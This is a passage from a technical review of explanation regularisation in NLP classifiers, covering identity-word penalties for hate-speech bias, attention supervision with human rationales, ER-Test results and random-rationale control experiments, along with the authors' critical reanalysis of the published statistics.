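For classifiers trained on Gab posts, the stronger SOC penalty more than halved the false positives on news articles. The drop of 12 points is large compared with the standard deviations of 4.8 and 2.6 points. News articles differ greatly from the training posts, and the false positive rate doesn't depend on attribution scores, so the drop is good evidence that the classifiers' behaviour changed.

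Deleting the words reduced false positives just as much on Gab but missed more hate speech. On Stormfront, deletion gave the highest recall but barely reduced false positives. The penalty did not consistently help classifiers recognise hate speech from the other site. With $\alpha=1$, F1 fell from 42.8% to 39.2% for classifiers trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront, and rose from 53.8% to 56.8% in the other direction.

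Deleting identity words therefore remains a serious alternative. *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT* (Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu, 2022) also reports less bias after masking the words that name the targeted communities.

### Spreading attention instead of listing words

Attanasio and colleagues object that anyone who makes a list must know in advance which groups a classifier will treat unfairly. Their method has no list and no target words. It encourages every token $i$ to spread its attention over the sentence, which they measure by entropy:

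$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \alpha\sum_{\text{layers}} \overline{H}$$

The weight $a_{ij}$ is how much token $i$ attends to token $j$, and $\overline{H}$ is the average entropy in a layer. The idea is that a word that draws on more of its context is less likely to determine the label alone.

They compared this with the SOC penalty on template sentences, using Kennedy and colleagues' list. The table gives the average AUC, in per cent, within the sentences for each identity word over ten runs.

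| Training | Misogyny, English | Misogyny, Italian | Hate speech with various targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 71.0 | 47.3 | 69.4 |
| SOC penalty | 78.1 | 45.5 (translated list) | 56.2 |
| SOC penalty without "woman" and "women" | 68.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Attention entropy | 80.1 | 48.6 | 74.3 |

The Italian results are all worse than guessing. In the last column, the entropy-trained classifier has a higher AUC but also a problem with false positives. Half of those templates are hateful, and the classifier had an F1 of 67.5% for the hateful class and a weighted F1 of 40.1%. Flagging every sentence would give 66.7% and 33.3%. These figures imply that the classifier flagged most of the harmless templates, while plain BERT flagged only a minority. AUC doesn't measure this because it depends on the order of the scores, not on the threshold for a flag.

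Two details also cast doubt on whether the entropy term caused the improvements. First, the published formula applies a softmax to attention weights that already sum to 1, which makes them nearly equal. For a text of 20 tokens, the entropy can then vary only between 2.95 and 3.00. With 12 layers and $\alpha = 0.01$, the term can change the loss by at most about 0.005. Second, the entropy models trained for 20 passes through the data, while the other BERT models stopped early once validation loss no longer improved.

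### Training attention on human rationales

The trials described so far used a word list to specify what the classifier should ignore. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) instead trained attention towards words that annotators had highlighted as reasons for calling a post hateful or offensive. These rationales can include the name of the targeted community. For harmless posts, the model was trained to give every word equal attention.

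They measured bias with three kinds of AUC for each community:

- **Within the community:** toxic against harmless posts, all of which mention it.
- **False positives:** harmless posts that mention it against toxic posts that don't.
- **Missed abuse:** toxic posts that mention it against harmless posts that don't.

They then averaged over ten communities with a formula that gives most weight to the lowest values. Supervising the last layer's attention in BERT raised the three figures from 0.762 to 0.807, from 0.709 to 0.745 and from 0.757 to 0.763. But word-level agreement between the attention scores and the human rationales, measured by F1, fell from 0.497 to 0.411, so the reduction in bias did not come from better agreement with the words people highlighted.

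Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, where they supervised a single attention head in the eighth of BERT's twelve layers. As they raised the penalty weight from 0 to 100, word-level agreement rose from 0.122 to 0.678, while the AUC within communities stayed between 0.711 and 0.722. This measure of bias thus barely changed despite a large change in the guided scores, as one would expect if the other heads and layers could still carry the same information.

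Eilertsen and colleagues report a missed-abuse AUC of 0.835, well above the 0.757 that Mathew and colleagues published for plain BERT. But the two set-ups are hard to compare. Even without a penalty, the newer BERT had a lower AUC within communities than the older one, so something other than the rationales must account for some of the difference between the papers.

### Newer tests and larger models

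In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested penalties on identity words much more broadly. They used two datasets of online comments and considered race, gender and religion separately. They left out comments that referred to a group with slurs, because a slur is reasonable evidence of toxicity. The study covered many attribution methods, with BERT and RoBERTa as well as prompted language models of up to 8 billion parameters.

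They measured the gap between groups by adding up each group's distance from the average error rate. With two groups, this equals the difference between their error rates. They also measured reliance on group words directly, by replacing the words for one group with those for another and recording the change in the predicted probability.

Ordinary BERT had hardly any gap in false positives for race (0.5 points) or gender (0.03 points), but the gaps in missed abuse were far larger, at 10 and 12 points. Attribution penalties consistently reduced the gaps in missed abuse, mostly with little or no loss of accuracy. For race, they also reduced the effect of swapping identity words. The same pattern held across the models trained and on the second dataset. This supports the early claim that such penalties can change behaviour, but the main benefit was smaller gaps in missed abuse rather than the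 reduction in false positives that first motivated the penalties.

Wang and colleagues chose the penalty strength based on both fairness and accuracy on held-out data, and they believe this is why their results are better than those of an earlier study that tuned for accuracy alone. They also chose a separate model for each fairness measure, so a single classifier may not show all of the improvements.

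They also retested attention entropy, but its effects were small and mixed, unlike the broad success reported in the 2022 paper. The gap in missed abuse rose from 10.0 to 11.7 points for race and fell from 12.0 to 7.1 for gender. The effect of swapping racial terms hardly changed, from 3.2 to 3.0 points of probability.

Adding copies of the training comments with the identity words swapped reduced reliance on those words much more, bringing the average effect of swapping racial terms down to 0.5 points. But the gap between the two racial groups in how much abuse the classifier missed rose to 18.5 points. A classifier can treat two words almost identically and still make more mistakes about one group, because people attack different groups in different language.

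Large language models that have had none of this training still show a version of the problem. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) covers four recent models with at least 95% balanced accuracy on a standard set of hate-speech templates. Changing only the identity word reversed the model's judgement on 10.5% of hateful templates for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax. A model with high overall accuracy can therefore miss abuse against one group that it recognises against another. The study does not test an attribution penalty as a remedy.

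### Substitute words and missed abuse

A classifier that stops relying on "muslim" could rely on "mosques" instead, the kind of substitution described in the theory section. Kennedy and colleagues ranked words by their average SOC score before and after training. "Muslim" fell by 1,855 places, and the unlisted words "mosques" and "muhammad" also fell, by 260 and 635 places, which is evidence against this substitution. The words that rose included "poisoned" and "infection", which the researchers interpret as the language of hate speech, and "stayed" and "ought", which have no obvious connection with it.

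These rankings aren't conclusive, because they come from the same attribution method as the penalty. A behavioural test would use harmless sentences about mosques or Ramadan that contain none of the listed words. The templates of Liu and Avci vary only the identity word, and Kennedy and colleagues selected their news articles because they contained listed words. The deletion experiment on Gab does show that other words cause errors, because with all 25 words gone, the classifier still flagged 10% of the news articles. The penalty brought false positives down to this level but not clearly below it.

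Whether the training makes classifiers miss real abuse depends on the data. Recall rose slightly on Gab and stayed the same on Stormfront with the stronger SOC penalty, but those figures cover all hateful posts, not just abuse aimed at the listed groups. The English misogyny data are a harder test because nearly all the abuse is about women. Attanasio and colleagues found that the SOC penalty lowered F1 for hateful tweets in those data from 70.2% to 60.5%, though it improved results on templates. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier ignores identity words even when someone uses one as an insult.

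A smaller gap in missed abuse doesn't rule out this harm either. If a classifier misses 20% of the abuse against one group and 30% against another, training could close the gap by raising the first rate to 30%, which would protect neither group better. Developers need to see each group's rate before and after training, as well as the gap.

### Who chooses the list

The penalty can help only the groups whose identity words are on its list. When Attanasio and colleagues removed just "woman" and "women" from the list and kept suppressing the other identity words, AUC on the misogyny templates fell from 78.1% to 68.6%, below plain BERT's.

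Gaps in the word list may also explain why the SOC penalty did so badly on hate speech with various targets. Only nine of the 50 identity terms in that test's templates are on Kennedy and colleagues' list, which lacks "Christian", "asian", "bisexual" and "deaf", among others. The list came from the strongest predictors in Gab posts, so it reflects whom the users of one website attacked at one time. It also treats "democrat" as an identity word, like "jewish".

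Even when words are chosen automatically, someone has to decide which ones a classifier may use. Attanasio and colleagues used low attention entropy to find the words that a classifier had overfitted. For English misogyny, the ten strongest included "girls" and "trying", but also "stupid" and several obscenities. Entropy doesn't separate the shortcuts from the words that are often good evidence of abuse. The researchers warn against treating such lists as complete or building new models from them alone.

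## Benchmarks: human-chosen words and accuracy on unseen datasets

The penalties on identity words trained a classifier to ignore those words. Benchmark studies instead train classifiers to give higher attribution scores to words that people marked, and usually measure success by accuracy. Researchers hope that a classifier trained to rely on words like "dull" and "gripping" will still work on reviews from another website, where Smith's name doesn't help.

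Accuracy on the training domain is a poor measure of this, because test sentences from that domain contain the same shortcuts as the training sentences. Joshi and colleagues therefore designed ER-Test to add three harder measures. The simplest is accuracy on an unseen dataset, which has the same labels but comes from a different source.

To make a contrast set, someone edits each test example just enough to change its correct label, for instance by turning "Smith's new film is dull" into "Smith's new film is gripping". A classifier that treats "Smith" as a sign of a negative review labels both sentences negative and gets the second wrong. Contrast consistency is the share of examples for which the classifier labels the original and every edited version correctly.

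Functional tests use template sentences that each check one ability, such as handling negation or ignoring a typo. They are less realistic than the other two measures, but their failures are easier to interpret.

### What ER-Test found

Joshi and colleagues used BigBird, a transformer that can read texts of up to 4,096 tokens. They trained it on SST, a set of single sentences from film reviews, and tested it on product reviews from Amazon, restaurant reviews from Yelp, and full-length film reviews from the Movies dataset.

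They also trained it on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The training pairs came from e-SNLI, which includes highlighted words, and the unseen pairs came from MNLI, which covers a wider range of speech and writing.

Joshi and colleagues took attribution scores from Input×Gradient, last-layer attention or UNIREX, an extractor that learns to produce scores. They paired each source with six comparison functions: the four described earlier, binary cross-entropy, and Huber loss, which treats small errors like squared error and large ones like absolute error. They trained each of the 18 combinations with three random seeds.

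Before comparing a raw score $r$ with the ones and zeros of the human rationale, they converted it to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-100r}}.$$

As a result, under Input×Gradient, an unmarked word with a raw score of zero ends up at 0.5, halfway between its target of zero and a marked word's target of one. Only a negative raw score brings it close to zero, so the loss trains the model to treat unmarked words as evidence against the correct label rather than as irrelevant.

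The table shows some of the best and worst results as percentages, with standard deviations for the unseen datasets. The figures are accuracy for the reviews and F1 for the sentence pairs.

| Training | SST | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 94.2 | 92.1 ± 2.7 | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 ± 4.4 |
| Input×Gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 94.6 ± 0.3 | 95.5 ± 1.3 | 78.8 | 52.4 ± 4.5 |
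| Input×Gradient, order loss | 94.4 | 88.0 ± 6.4 | 84.5 ± 10.2 | 79.1 | 55.3 ± 3.6 |
| Attention, KL divergence | 94.3 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 96.7 ± 0.8 | 77.4 | 49.7 ± 2.5 |
| UNIREX, binary cross-entropy | 94.1 | 83.6 ± 6.4 | 74.7 ± 14.5 | 69.1 | 40.9 ± 1.2 |

Across all 18 combinations, accuracy on SST stayed between 93.8% and 94.9%, while accuracy on Movies ranged from 74.7% to 96.7%, so testing only on SST would have missed both the improvements and the failures. Order loss with Input×Gradient gave the highest F1 on MNLI but lowered accuracy on Movies. UNIREX often did worse than ordinary training, perhaps because Joshi and colleagues did not train it for faithfulness, to save computation.

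The statistical evidence for the film-review gains is weak. Joshi and colleagues give Input×Gradient with absolute error as an example of a significant improvement on unseen data. They used a one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages while allowing for different spreads. On the published figures for Movies, this test gives a p-value of about 0.14, well above their threshold of 0.05. The ordinary classifiers' accuracy varied so much that even if the models trained with this combination had reached 100% in all three runs, the p-value would have been about 0.06. The combination also misses the threshold on Amazon, Yelp and MNLI. The order-loss result on MNLI meets it, with a p-value of about 0.03.

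Six of the seven MNLI averages for ordinary training and Input×Gradient also appear, with identical standard deviations, as accuracies on LIT, another set of sentence pairs. One column is probably a copying error, so the rise from 46.2% to 55.3% may not be a result on MNLI.

On contrast sets made from film reviews, training with Input×Gradient and absolute error raised consistency from 73.9% to 81.5%. On LIT, consistency changed little. It was 16.8% with ordinary training, 19.3% with the best of the 18 combinations, and 16.2% with Input×Gradient and order loss.

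Results on the functional tests were also mixed. Input×Gradient reduced the average failure rate, but its effect varied widely between tests. With absolute error, failures on edits that turn a negative sentence positive fell from 59.7% to 37.5%. In the inference tests, the same training reduced failures on negated second sentences from 50.9% to 9.8%, but raised failures on antonyms from 71.7% to 84.6%.

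A smaller experiment on hate speech shows how much the choice of target can matter. Joshi and colleagues trained on Stormfront sentences with a list of identity words, using Input×Gradient. The sum of false-positive gaps between groups rose from 1.11 to between 1.39 and 2.18 with four of the five comparison functions they tried, and fell to 0.56 with the fifth, order loss. Unlike the penalties of Liu and Avci or Kennedy and colleagues, these losses gave every unlisted word a target of 1, even if it had nothing to do with hate speech. Order loss only requires the unlisted words to outrank the listed ones.

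### What the annotations cost

Marking words in every training sentence takes time, so Joshi and colleagues tried quicker substitutes. They merged their two dictionaries of emotional words into a list of about 170,000 entries, and 93% of the SST training sentences contained at least one of them. With Input×Gradient and absolute error, accuracy on Movies was 95.8% with the list and 95.5% with sentence-by-sentence rationales. On Yelp it was 94.1% with the list and 94.6% with the rationales, and contrast consistency was 83.5% with the list and 81.5% with the rationales.

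The list did worse on functional tests, where only one of the combinations trained with it beat ordinary training. Still, its results on real reviews suggest that the gains there, if real, don't depend on anyone judging individual sentences.

They also tried annotating only part of the training data. When they chose the sentences at random, accuracy on Movies was 92.4% with 5% of the sentences annotated, 86.2% with 15%, 89.8% with 50% and 95.5% with all of them. Ordinary training gave 89.8%. Much of this variation is probably noise, since there is no obvious reason for annotations to help at 5%, hurt at 15% and help again at 100%.

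Annotating only the 5% of sentences whose highest attribution scores were lowest gave 96.5% accuracy, slightly better than annotating every sentence. But the software ensured that at least a third of every training batch had annotations, so the model must have seen each annotated sentence far more often than the others. This repetition may itself have affected accuracy.

To help decide whether to pay people for rationales or for more labels, Joshi and colleagues timed 178 crowd workers on 200 SST sentences. On average, labelling a sentence took 141 seconds, marking the words that supported a known label took 110, and doing both took 263. They then compared what each kind of work would add to a set of 1,000 labelled sentences in the same time. In 24 hours, a worker could label 615 new sentences or mark the words in 783 of the existing ones.

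One estimate is that 30 minutes of marking words improves accuracy on unseen reviews about as much as 24 hours of labelling. Half an hour covers only 16 sentences out of 1,000, so the claim needs strong evidence, which the contrast-set results don't provide. Consistency was 71.8% before any extra work, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. It was 72.2% after 30 minutes of marking words and 71.6% after 24 hours of labelling. These differences are far too small to rank the two kinds of work.

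With more time, labels did better than rationales. Consistency reached 77.1% after 48 hours of labelling and 78.7% after 48 hours of collecting both labels and rationales. Rationales alone gave 73.4% after both 24 and 48 hours, and 48 hours was more than enough to annotate every sentence in the starting set. Rationales may be worth collecting when there are no new texts to label, but this experiment doesn't show that they are a good use of annotation time in general.

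Training on more labelled examples can also bring attention closer to human rationales, even without a loss that rewards the match. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) measured how often the words with the highest attention matched words that people had marked in 2,446 medical reports. Adding the rationales to the training texts gave the most overlap. Adding more labelled reports instead gave nearly as much overlap with one of the two attention mechanisms, but not with the other.

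### A smaller gain over 25 runs

*Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) avoids most of the statistical problems by training BERT on about 550,000 sentence pairs and averaging the results over 25 random seeds.

In one sentence pair, the first sentence describes a wet brown dog swimming and the second says a dog is asleep in its bed. The annotator's explanation of the contradiction includes the words "dog", "sleeping" and "swims". Stacey and colleagues took target words from both such explanations and highlighted text, then averaged the two targets. They supervised each of the 12 attention heads in the last layer separately, ranked them by accuracy, and got the best results from supervising only the top three.

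The table gives accuracy in per cent. SNLI-hard contains the test pairs that a model gets wrong if it sees only the second sentence. HANS contains pairs designed to make simple rules fail, such as assuming that two sentences with the same words agree. ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to be difficult for models.

| Test set | Task loss only | With the attention loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
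| SNLI, same source | 89.77 | 90.17 | +0.40 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | +0.79 |
| MNLI, matched | 72.28 | 73.19 | +0.91 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | +1.59 |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.40 |

The gains on SNLI, SNLI-hard and MNLI remain significant after a correction for testing on seven datasets, but the gain on HANS does not. Shuffling the targets lowered accuracy below that of ordinary training, so the choice of words seems to matter here.

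This is good evidence that human rationales can improve accuracy on unseen data, but by about one point. For DeBERTa, a stronger model, accuracy on SNLI rose only from 92.59% to 92.69%.

The attention loss also did little to remove the known shortcut of judging a pair by its second sentence. Accuracy on SNLI-hard was 10.4 points lower than on the full test set before the training and 10.0 points lower after it. The summary token did attend more to the first sentence, even in the layer below the supervised one, where that sentence's share of attention rose from 31% to 55%, so the training changed more than the supervised heads. But attention in that layer still does not measure how much the answer depends on the first sentence.

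### Fourteen tasks and four models

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, by Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, tests whether such gains carry over to other tasks and models. They trained BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, which have 110 to 160 million parameters, on 14 versions of six datasets, with three seeds for each. Each word can attend to the whole text in BERT and ModernBERT, but only to itself and earlier words in Pythia and GPT-Neo.

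The explanation loss compared last-layer attention with the marked words. Kamp and colleagues divided the F1 after training with this loss by the F1 after ordinary training, so a ratio above 1 is an improvement. They called an improvement consistent if a 95% interval, estimated by resampling the three runs, lay entirely above 1.

| Model | Tasks with an average gain, out of 14 | Share of those gains that were consistent |
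|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 | 83% |
| Pythia | 7 | 43% |
| ModernBERT | 8 | 25% |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0% |

Average performance improved in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task, and 10 of these gains were consistent. Applying the same standard to the published intervals gives six consistent losses. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that intervals based on three runs are rough, but the results clearly don't show a general improvement.

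The best result for BERT was on argument detection, where a classifier decides whether a sentence contains an argument about a given topic. On topics not seen in training, F1 rose by 14%, from 0.69 to about 0.79. On familiar topics it rose by only 1%, from 0.81 to about 0.82. Explanation regularisation therefore removed most of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar topics, which is the kind of improvement it is meant to produce. However, F1 on unfamiliar topics fell by 3% for ModernBERT and GPT-Neo and by 7% for Pythia.

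Argument detection may also suit the method unusually well. The rationale is made up of the words that someone labelled as the argument, so it contains the answer as well as the evidence for it. Rationales for film reviews are less precise, since a reviewer can express the same verdict in several places.

ModernBERT had the largest gain, 22% on hate speech, but its F1 rose from 0.50 to about 0.61, still below the 0.66 that BERT scored without rationales. Here the attention loss partly made up for poor ordinary training.

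### Whether sufficiency predicts a benefit

It would be useful to know in advance which rationales are worth training on. One candidate is sufficiency, the faithfulness measure introduced earlier, applied here to the human rationale:

$$\text{suff}(x) = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r).$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $x$ is the full text and $r$ is the text with only the rationale left. Kamp and colleagues expected rationales with low scores to help most in training.

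Across the six datasets, the correlation for BERT was moderate and in the expected direction (−0.49), but with so few datasets it could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.33$). For the other models, there was little or no relation.

They then looked at individual texts from the tasks where rationales had helped each model most and least. The result contradicted their expectation. Rationales had helped BERT most in argument detection on unfamiliar topics, where the regularised model's accuracy was 62 points higher on the tenth of texts with the highest scores than on the tenth with the lowest. In the task where rationales had helped BERT least, the difference was 15 points. GPT-Neo showed a similar pattern, while the differences for Pythia and ModernBERT were small.

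Part of this result follows from the formula. A score of 0.6 is possible only if the model gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.6 on the full text, which makes the prediction correct. A score of −0.6 means this probability is at most 0.4, so with two labels the prediction is wrong. High scores are therefore associated with correct predictions even if the rationale is useless for training.

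Kamp and colleagues conclude that the measure mainly reflects how the words outside the rationale affect the prediction, and propose calling it "contextual impact". A low score means that the marked words are enough for the current model. It doesn't show whether the model would learn anything from training on them. For example, a model that already relies on "dull" has little to learn from a rationale that marks it.

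### Why the results disagree

Three of the teams trained on sentence pairs with highlighted words and tested on MNLI, so their results are easy to compare. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini used the learned extractor described earlier. The row for Joshi and colleagues shows their best combination.

| Study | Same source | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues, F1 | 76.2 → 79.1 | 46.2 → 55.3 |
| Stacey and colleagues, accuracy | 89.8 → 90.2 | 72.3 → 73.2 |
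| Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, F1 | 90.5 → 90.4 | 74.8 → 74.1 |

The weakest baseline has by far the largest gain. Even with the extra loss, the models of Joshi and colleagues score well below the other teams' models trained without it, including on the training domain. The measures and models differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, the extra loss may help a poorly trained model but do little for a well-trained one, which would also fit the small gain for DeBERTa and the large one for ModernBERT on hate speech.

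Baselines also vary between runs of the same model. Kamp and colleagues used two versions of the hate-speech data with the same texts and labels. One marked every word that any annotator had highlighted, and the other marked only the words that all of them had highlighted. Ordinary training doesn't use these marks, so it should give the same results with either version, but ModernBERT's baseline F1 was 0.50 with one and 0.55 with the other. Chance or a difference in training settings must account for the five-point gap.

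Kamp and colleagues recommend the more inclusive marks because they gave higher ratios for most models. But multiplying each ratio by its baseline gives final scores that are nearly equal under both sets of marks for BERT and GPT-Neo, and slightly higher with the stricter marks for Pythia and ModernBERT. The inclusive marks' higher ratios seem to come mainly from lower baselines.

Three seeds are too few to average out swings this large. The ER-Test baseline had a standard deviation of 6.8 points over three runs on Movies, so at least one run scored below 86%. A single better run would have removed much of the apparent benefit. When Ferreira and colleagues repeated the comparison with 15 seeds, the average gain on Movies was at most about two points.

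The details of the loss probably matter too. Stacey and colleagues chose the heads and the weight of the explanation loss by validation accuracy, and scaled the targets so that attention could match them. Kamp and colleagues weighted both losses equally and used a raw target of 1 for every marked word, which attention usually can't match. Kamp and colleagues' mixed results are therefore good evidence against expecting a standard recipe to help, but weaker evidence about what careful tuning could achieve on each task.

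### Accuracy is not reliance

Higher accuracy, even on unseen data, is not evidence that a model relies more on the marked words. An additional loss can steer training away from a poor solution without changing which words the model uses. It can also change how long training lasts. Joshi and colleagues stopped training based on the sum of the task loss and the explanation loss, so models trained with an explanation loss had a different stopping rule from those trained without one.

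Contrast sets test reliance more directly, because the edits change words that determine the correct label. But their results can also rise because a model has become more accurate. In ER-Test, a model trained the ordinary way classified 88.4% of the original film reviews and 85.1% of the edited ones correctly. If errors on the two were independent, consistency (getting both versions right) would be 75%, and it was actually 74%. For a model trained with Input×Gradient and absolute error, the same calculation gives 82%, and the actual figure was 81%. The gain in consistency therefore provides little evidence beyond the gains in accuracy.

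Agreement with people can also improve without any gain in accuracy. In Ghasemi Madani and Minervini's experiment, word-level agreement between the extractor's picks and the human highlights rose from 0.25 for the first model to 0.79 for the second on the training domain. On MNLI, deleting the picked words reduced the first model's confidence by an average of 0.21 and the second's by 0.31. This shows that the second model depended on its more human-like picks, but it doesn't measure a change in reliance on the same words, because the two models picked different ones. The second model's accuracy was still slightly lower on MNLI, and on HANS it fell from 67.1% to 66.1%.

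## Control experiments: random rationales and edited inputs

An explanation loss can raise accuracy without using what the annotators knew, because any second training goal may reduce overfitting. One way to check for this is to repeat the training with randomly marked words in place of the human rationales. If accuracy rises just as much, the choice of words didn't matter. Another check is to use the human rationales to edit the training texts, for instance by deleting "Smith", and then train without constraining the attribution scores. If this works as well or better, there is little reason to use attribution scores.

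Most experiments of both kinds use images, so how far they apply to text depends on the details of each.

### Random regions in visual question answering

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two methods that train the model's gradient scores to favour the image regions people consider relevant. HINT penalises differences between the model's ranking of the regions and the human ranking. SCR mainly penalises cases where an unimportant region scores higher than an important one.

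Both methods had raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CPv2, a dataset whose common answers differ between training and testing. For example, if most training answers to "What sport is this?" are "tennis" and most test answers are not, a model that answers from the question alone will do well in training and badly in testing.

Shrestha and colleagues retrained models with both methods, using either random scores or reversed human importance scores, which counted irrelevant regions as relevant. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. The model trained with neither method scored 40.1% on the test set and 84.0% on the training set.

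| Regions marked as relevant | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

Wrong rationales improve test accuracy as much as correct ones. Training accuracy falls, which suggests that the extra loss weakens the model's bias towards answers that were common in training. This helps on this test set, where the common answers differ. To check this explanation, the researchers replaced the explanation loss with a term that pushes the score of every possible answer towards zero, correct or not. Applying this term to just 1% of the training data gave 48.9% accuracy on the test set. On a version of the data where the common answers are the same in training and testing,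 HINT and SCR lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

The human marks did have some effect. Any two of the three HINT models trained on wrong marks were both right or both wrong on 94% to 97% of test questions, but each matched the model trained on human marks in this way on only 90% to 92%. Human marks also made the model's highest-scoring region more likely to be relevant, but it was relevant for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

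The same thing could happen with text wherever the test set reverses a pattern in the training set, as in the experiments with planted words. This effect is less likely to explain gains on ordinary unseen datasets, where forgetting the training patterns has no such guaranteed benefit. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled their target words, accuracy fell below the level reached with ordinary training, so their one-point gain depended on the right words. By contrast, *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* (2023) found that randomly corrupting written explanations barely changed how much they helped a model identify relations between entities. But the model received those explanations as extra context, not as targets for its scores.

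The human marks may also have been too inaccurate to work better than random ones. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) found that a common method of selecting relevant objects by their position in the image marked an average of 5.4 objects per question in one training set. Matching by meaning left only 2.6 of these, so more than half of the marked objects were irrelevant. Text rationales avoid this problem because annotators mark the words directly.

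### Four objectives and a reply

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, showed that human marks can help in visual question answering if training uses them in more than one way. They added four objectives to the task loss, each of which has an equivalent for "Smith's new film is dull":

- **Sufficiency:** give the correct answer from the relevant features alone. The classifier should label "dull" negative.
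- **Uncertainty:** give every answer the same probability when the relevant features are missing. "Smith's new film is" should get 50% for each label.
- **Invariance:** give irrelevant features an attribution score of zero.
- **Alignment:** make the scores as a whole resemble the human marks.

The first two objectives edit the inputs, and the last two constrain the scores. The model receives each image as 15 or 36 detected objects, each represented by a list of numbers. Hiding an object means replacing its list, which is closer to hiding a word than to changing pixels.

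On CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with exact marks, the four objectives together raised accuracy from 71.4% to 72.8% on questions from the training distribution, and from 36.8% to 43.8% on shifted questions, which have a different mix of answers. With random marks, accuracy fell to 69.7% and 33.3%. Two datasets of photographs showed the same pattern, with smaller gains on the shifted questions. A stronger, pretrained model improved only from 73.8% to 74.8% on the shifted questions. Stronger models also gained less in the text benchmarks.

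Ying and colleagues also tested each objective alone, then replaced the human marks with random ones for one objective at a time, leaving the other three unchanged. The figures are accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI questions.

| Objective | Used alone, human marks | All four, random marks for this one |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 40.9 | 36.7 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3 | 41.9 |
| Invariance | 38.9 | 44.2 |
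| Alignment | 41.6 | 39.6 |

The invariance objective, which is closest to the penalty of Ross and colleagues, worked just as well with random marks, so its benefit seems to be general regularisation. Alignment provides the strongest evidence here for constraining scores. It added 4.8 points by itself, slightly more than sufficiency did, and it hurt performance when the marks were random.

The harm from random marks overstates how much the human marks contributed, though, because a randomly marked objective works against the other three. The design of the control also matters. For sufficiency, the control hid the same random objects in an image throughout training, which may have permanently removed the object the question was about. When the researchers instead hid new random objects each time, and used no other objective, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 39.1%. More than half of the 4.1-point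 gain from sufficiency therefore required no human marks. Anyone running this control on text should try both versions.

Accuracy improved, but the model's scores did not become more human-like overall. Their rank correlation with the human marks was 0.29 after ordinary training and 0.23 with all four objectives. Alignment alone gave the highest correlation, 0.37, but was less accurate than the combination. Across individual predictions, Ying and colleagues found that plausible scores were associated with correct answers only when the scores were also faithful. Among the most faithful scores, the answer was correct about 90% of the time when the scores were most plausible and about 12.5% of the time when they were least plausible. They note that the relationship may not be causal.

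Their behavioural measures also need careful interpretation. Training raised accuracy with only the relevant objects visible from 48.8% to 76.7%, but training with random objects hidden raised it to 73.6%, so most of the rise came from practice with incomplete images. Similarly, a text classifier trained on shortened reviews would do better on deletion tests, whichever words it relied on.

### Better-placed scores without better predictions

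*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) compared score constraints with edited inputs on chest X-rays. In the first task, detecting an enlarged heart, 90% of the ill patients in the training set came from one hospital and 10% from another, and the test set reversed these proportions. In the second, detecting pneumonia, the shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The masks marked the area a doctor would look at, or in the first task excluded only the edges of the image.

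One method, GradMask, penalises gradients outside the mask. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalises any difference between the network's internal activations for the shuffled and original images. The control trains only on the shuffled images, with no additional loss. The table gives averages over ten runs. Overlap is the area shared by the mask and the pixels with the highest input-gradient scores, divided by the total area the two cover.

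| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

For pneumonia, GradMask's scores overlapped most with the marked area, but its predictions were no better than guessing. ActDiff gave the best predictions, but its scores moved slightly away from the marked area, whether measured with integrated gradients or occlusion. For the heart task, the shuffled images gave the highest AUC and the lowest overlap, though the results varied widely between runs. When the researchers removed the link between hospital and disease, GradMask still increased the overlap from 0.48 to 0.55, but AUC hardly changed.

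Viviano and colleagues suggest that the network may learn a pattern inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns outside it. A text classifier can do the same. If it has learned the meaning of "dull" from reviewers' verdicts, it may also give the word a high score in a plot summary, where no annotator marked it. That would be a mistake, but the classifier would not be relying on a shortcut such as the director's name.

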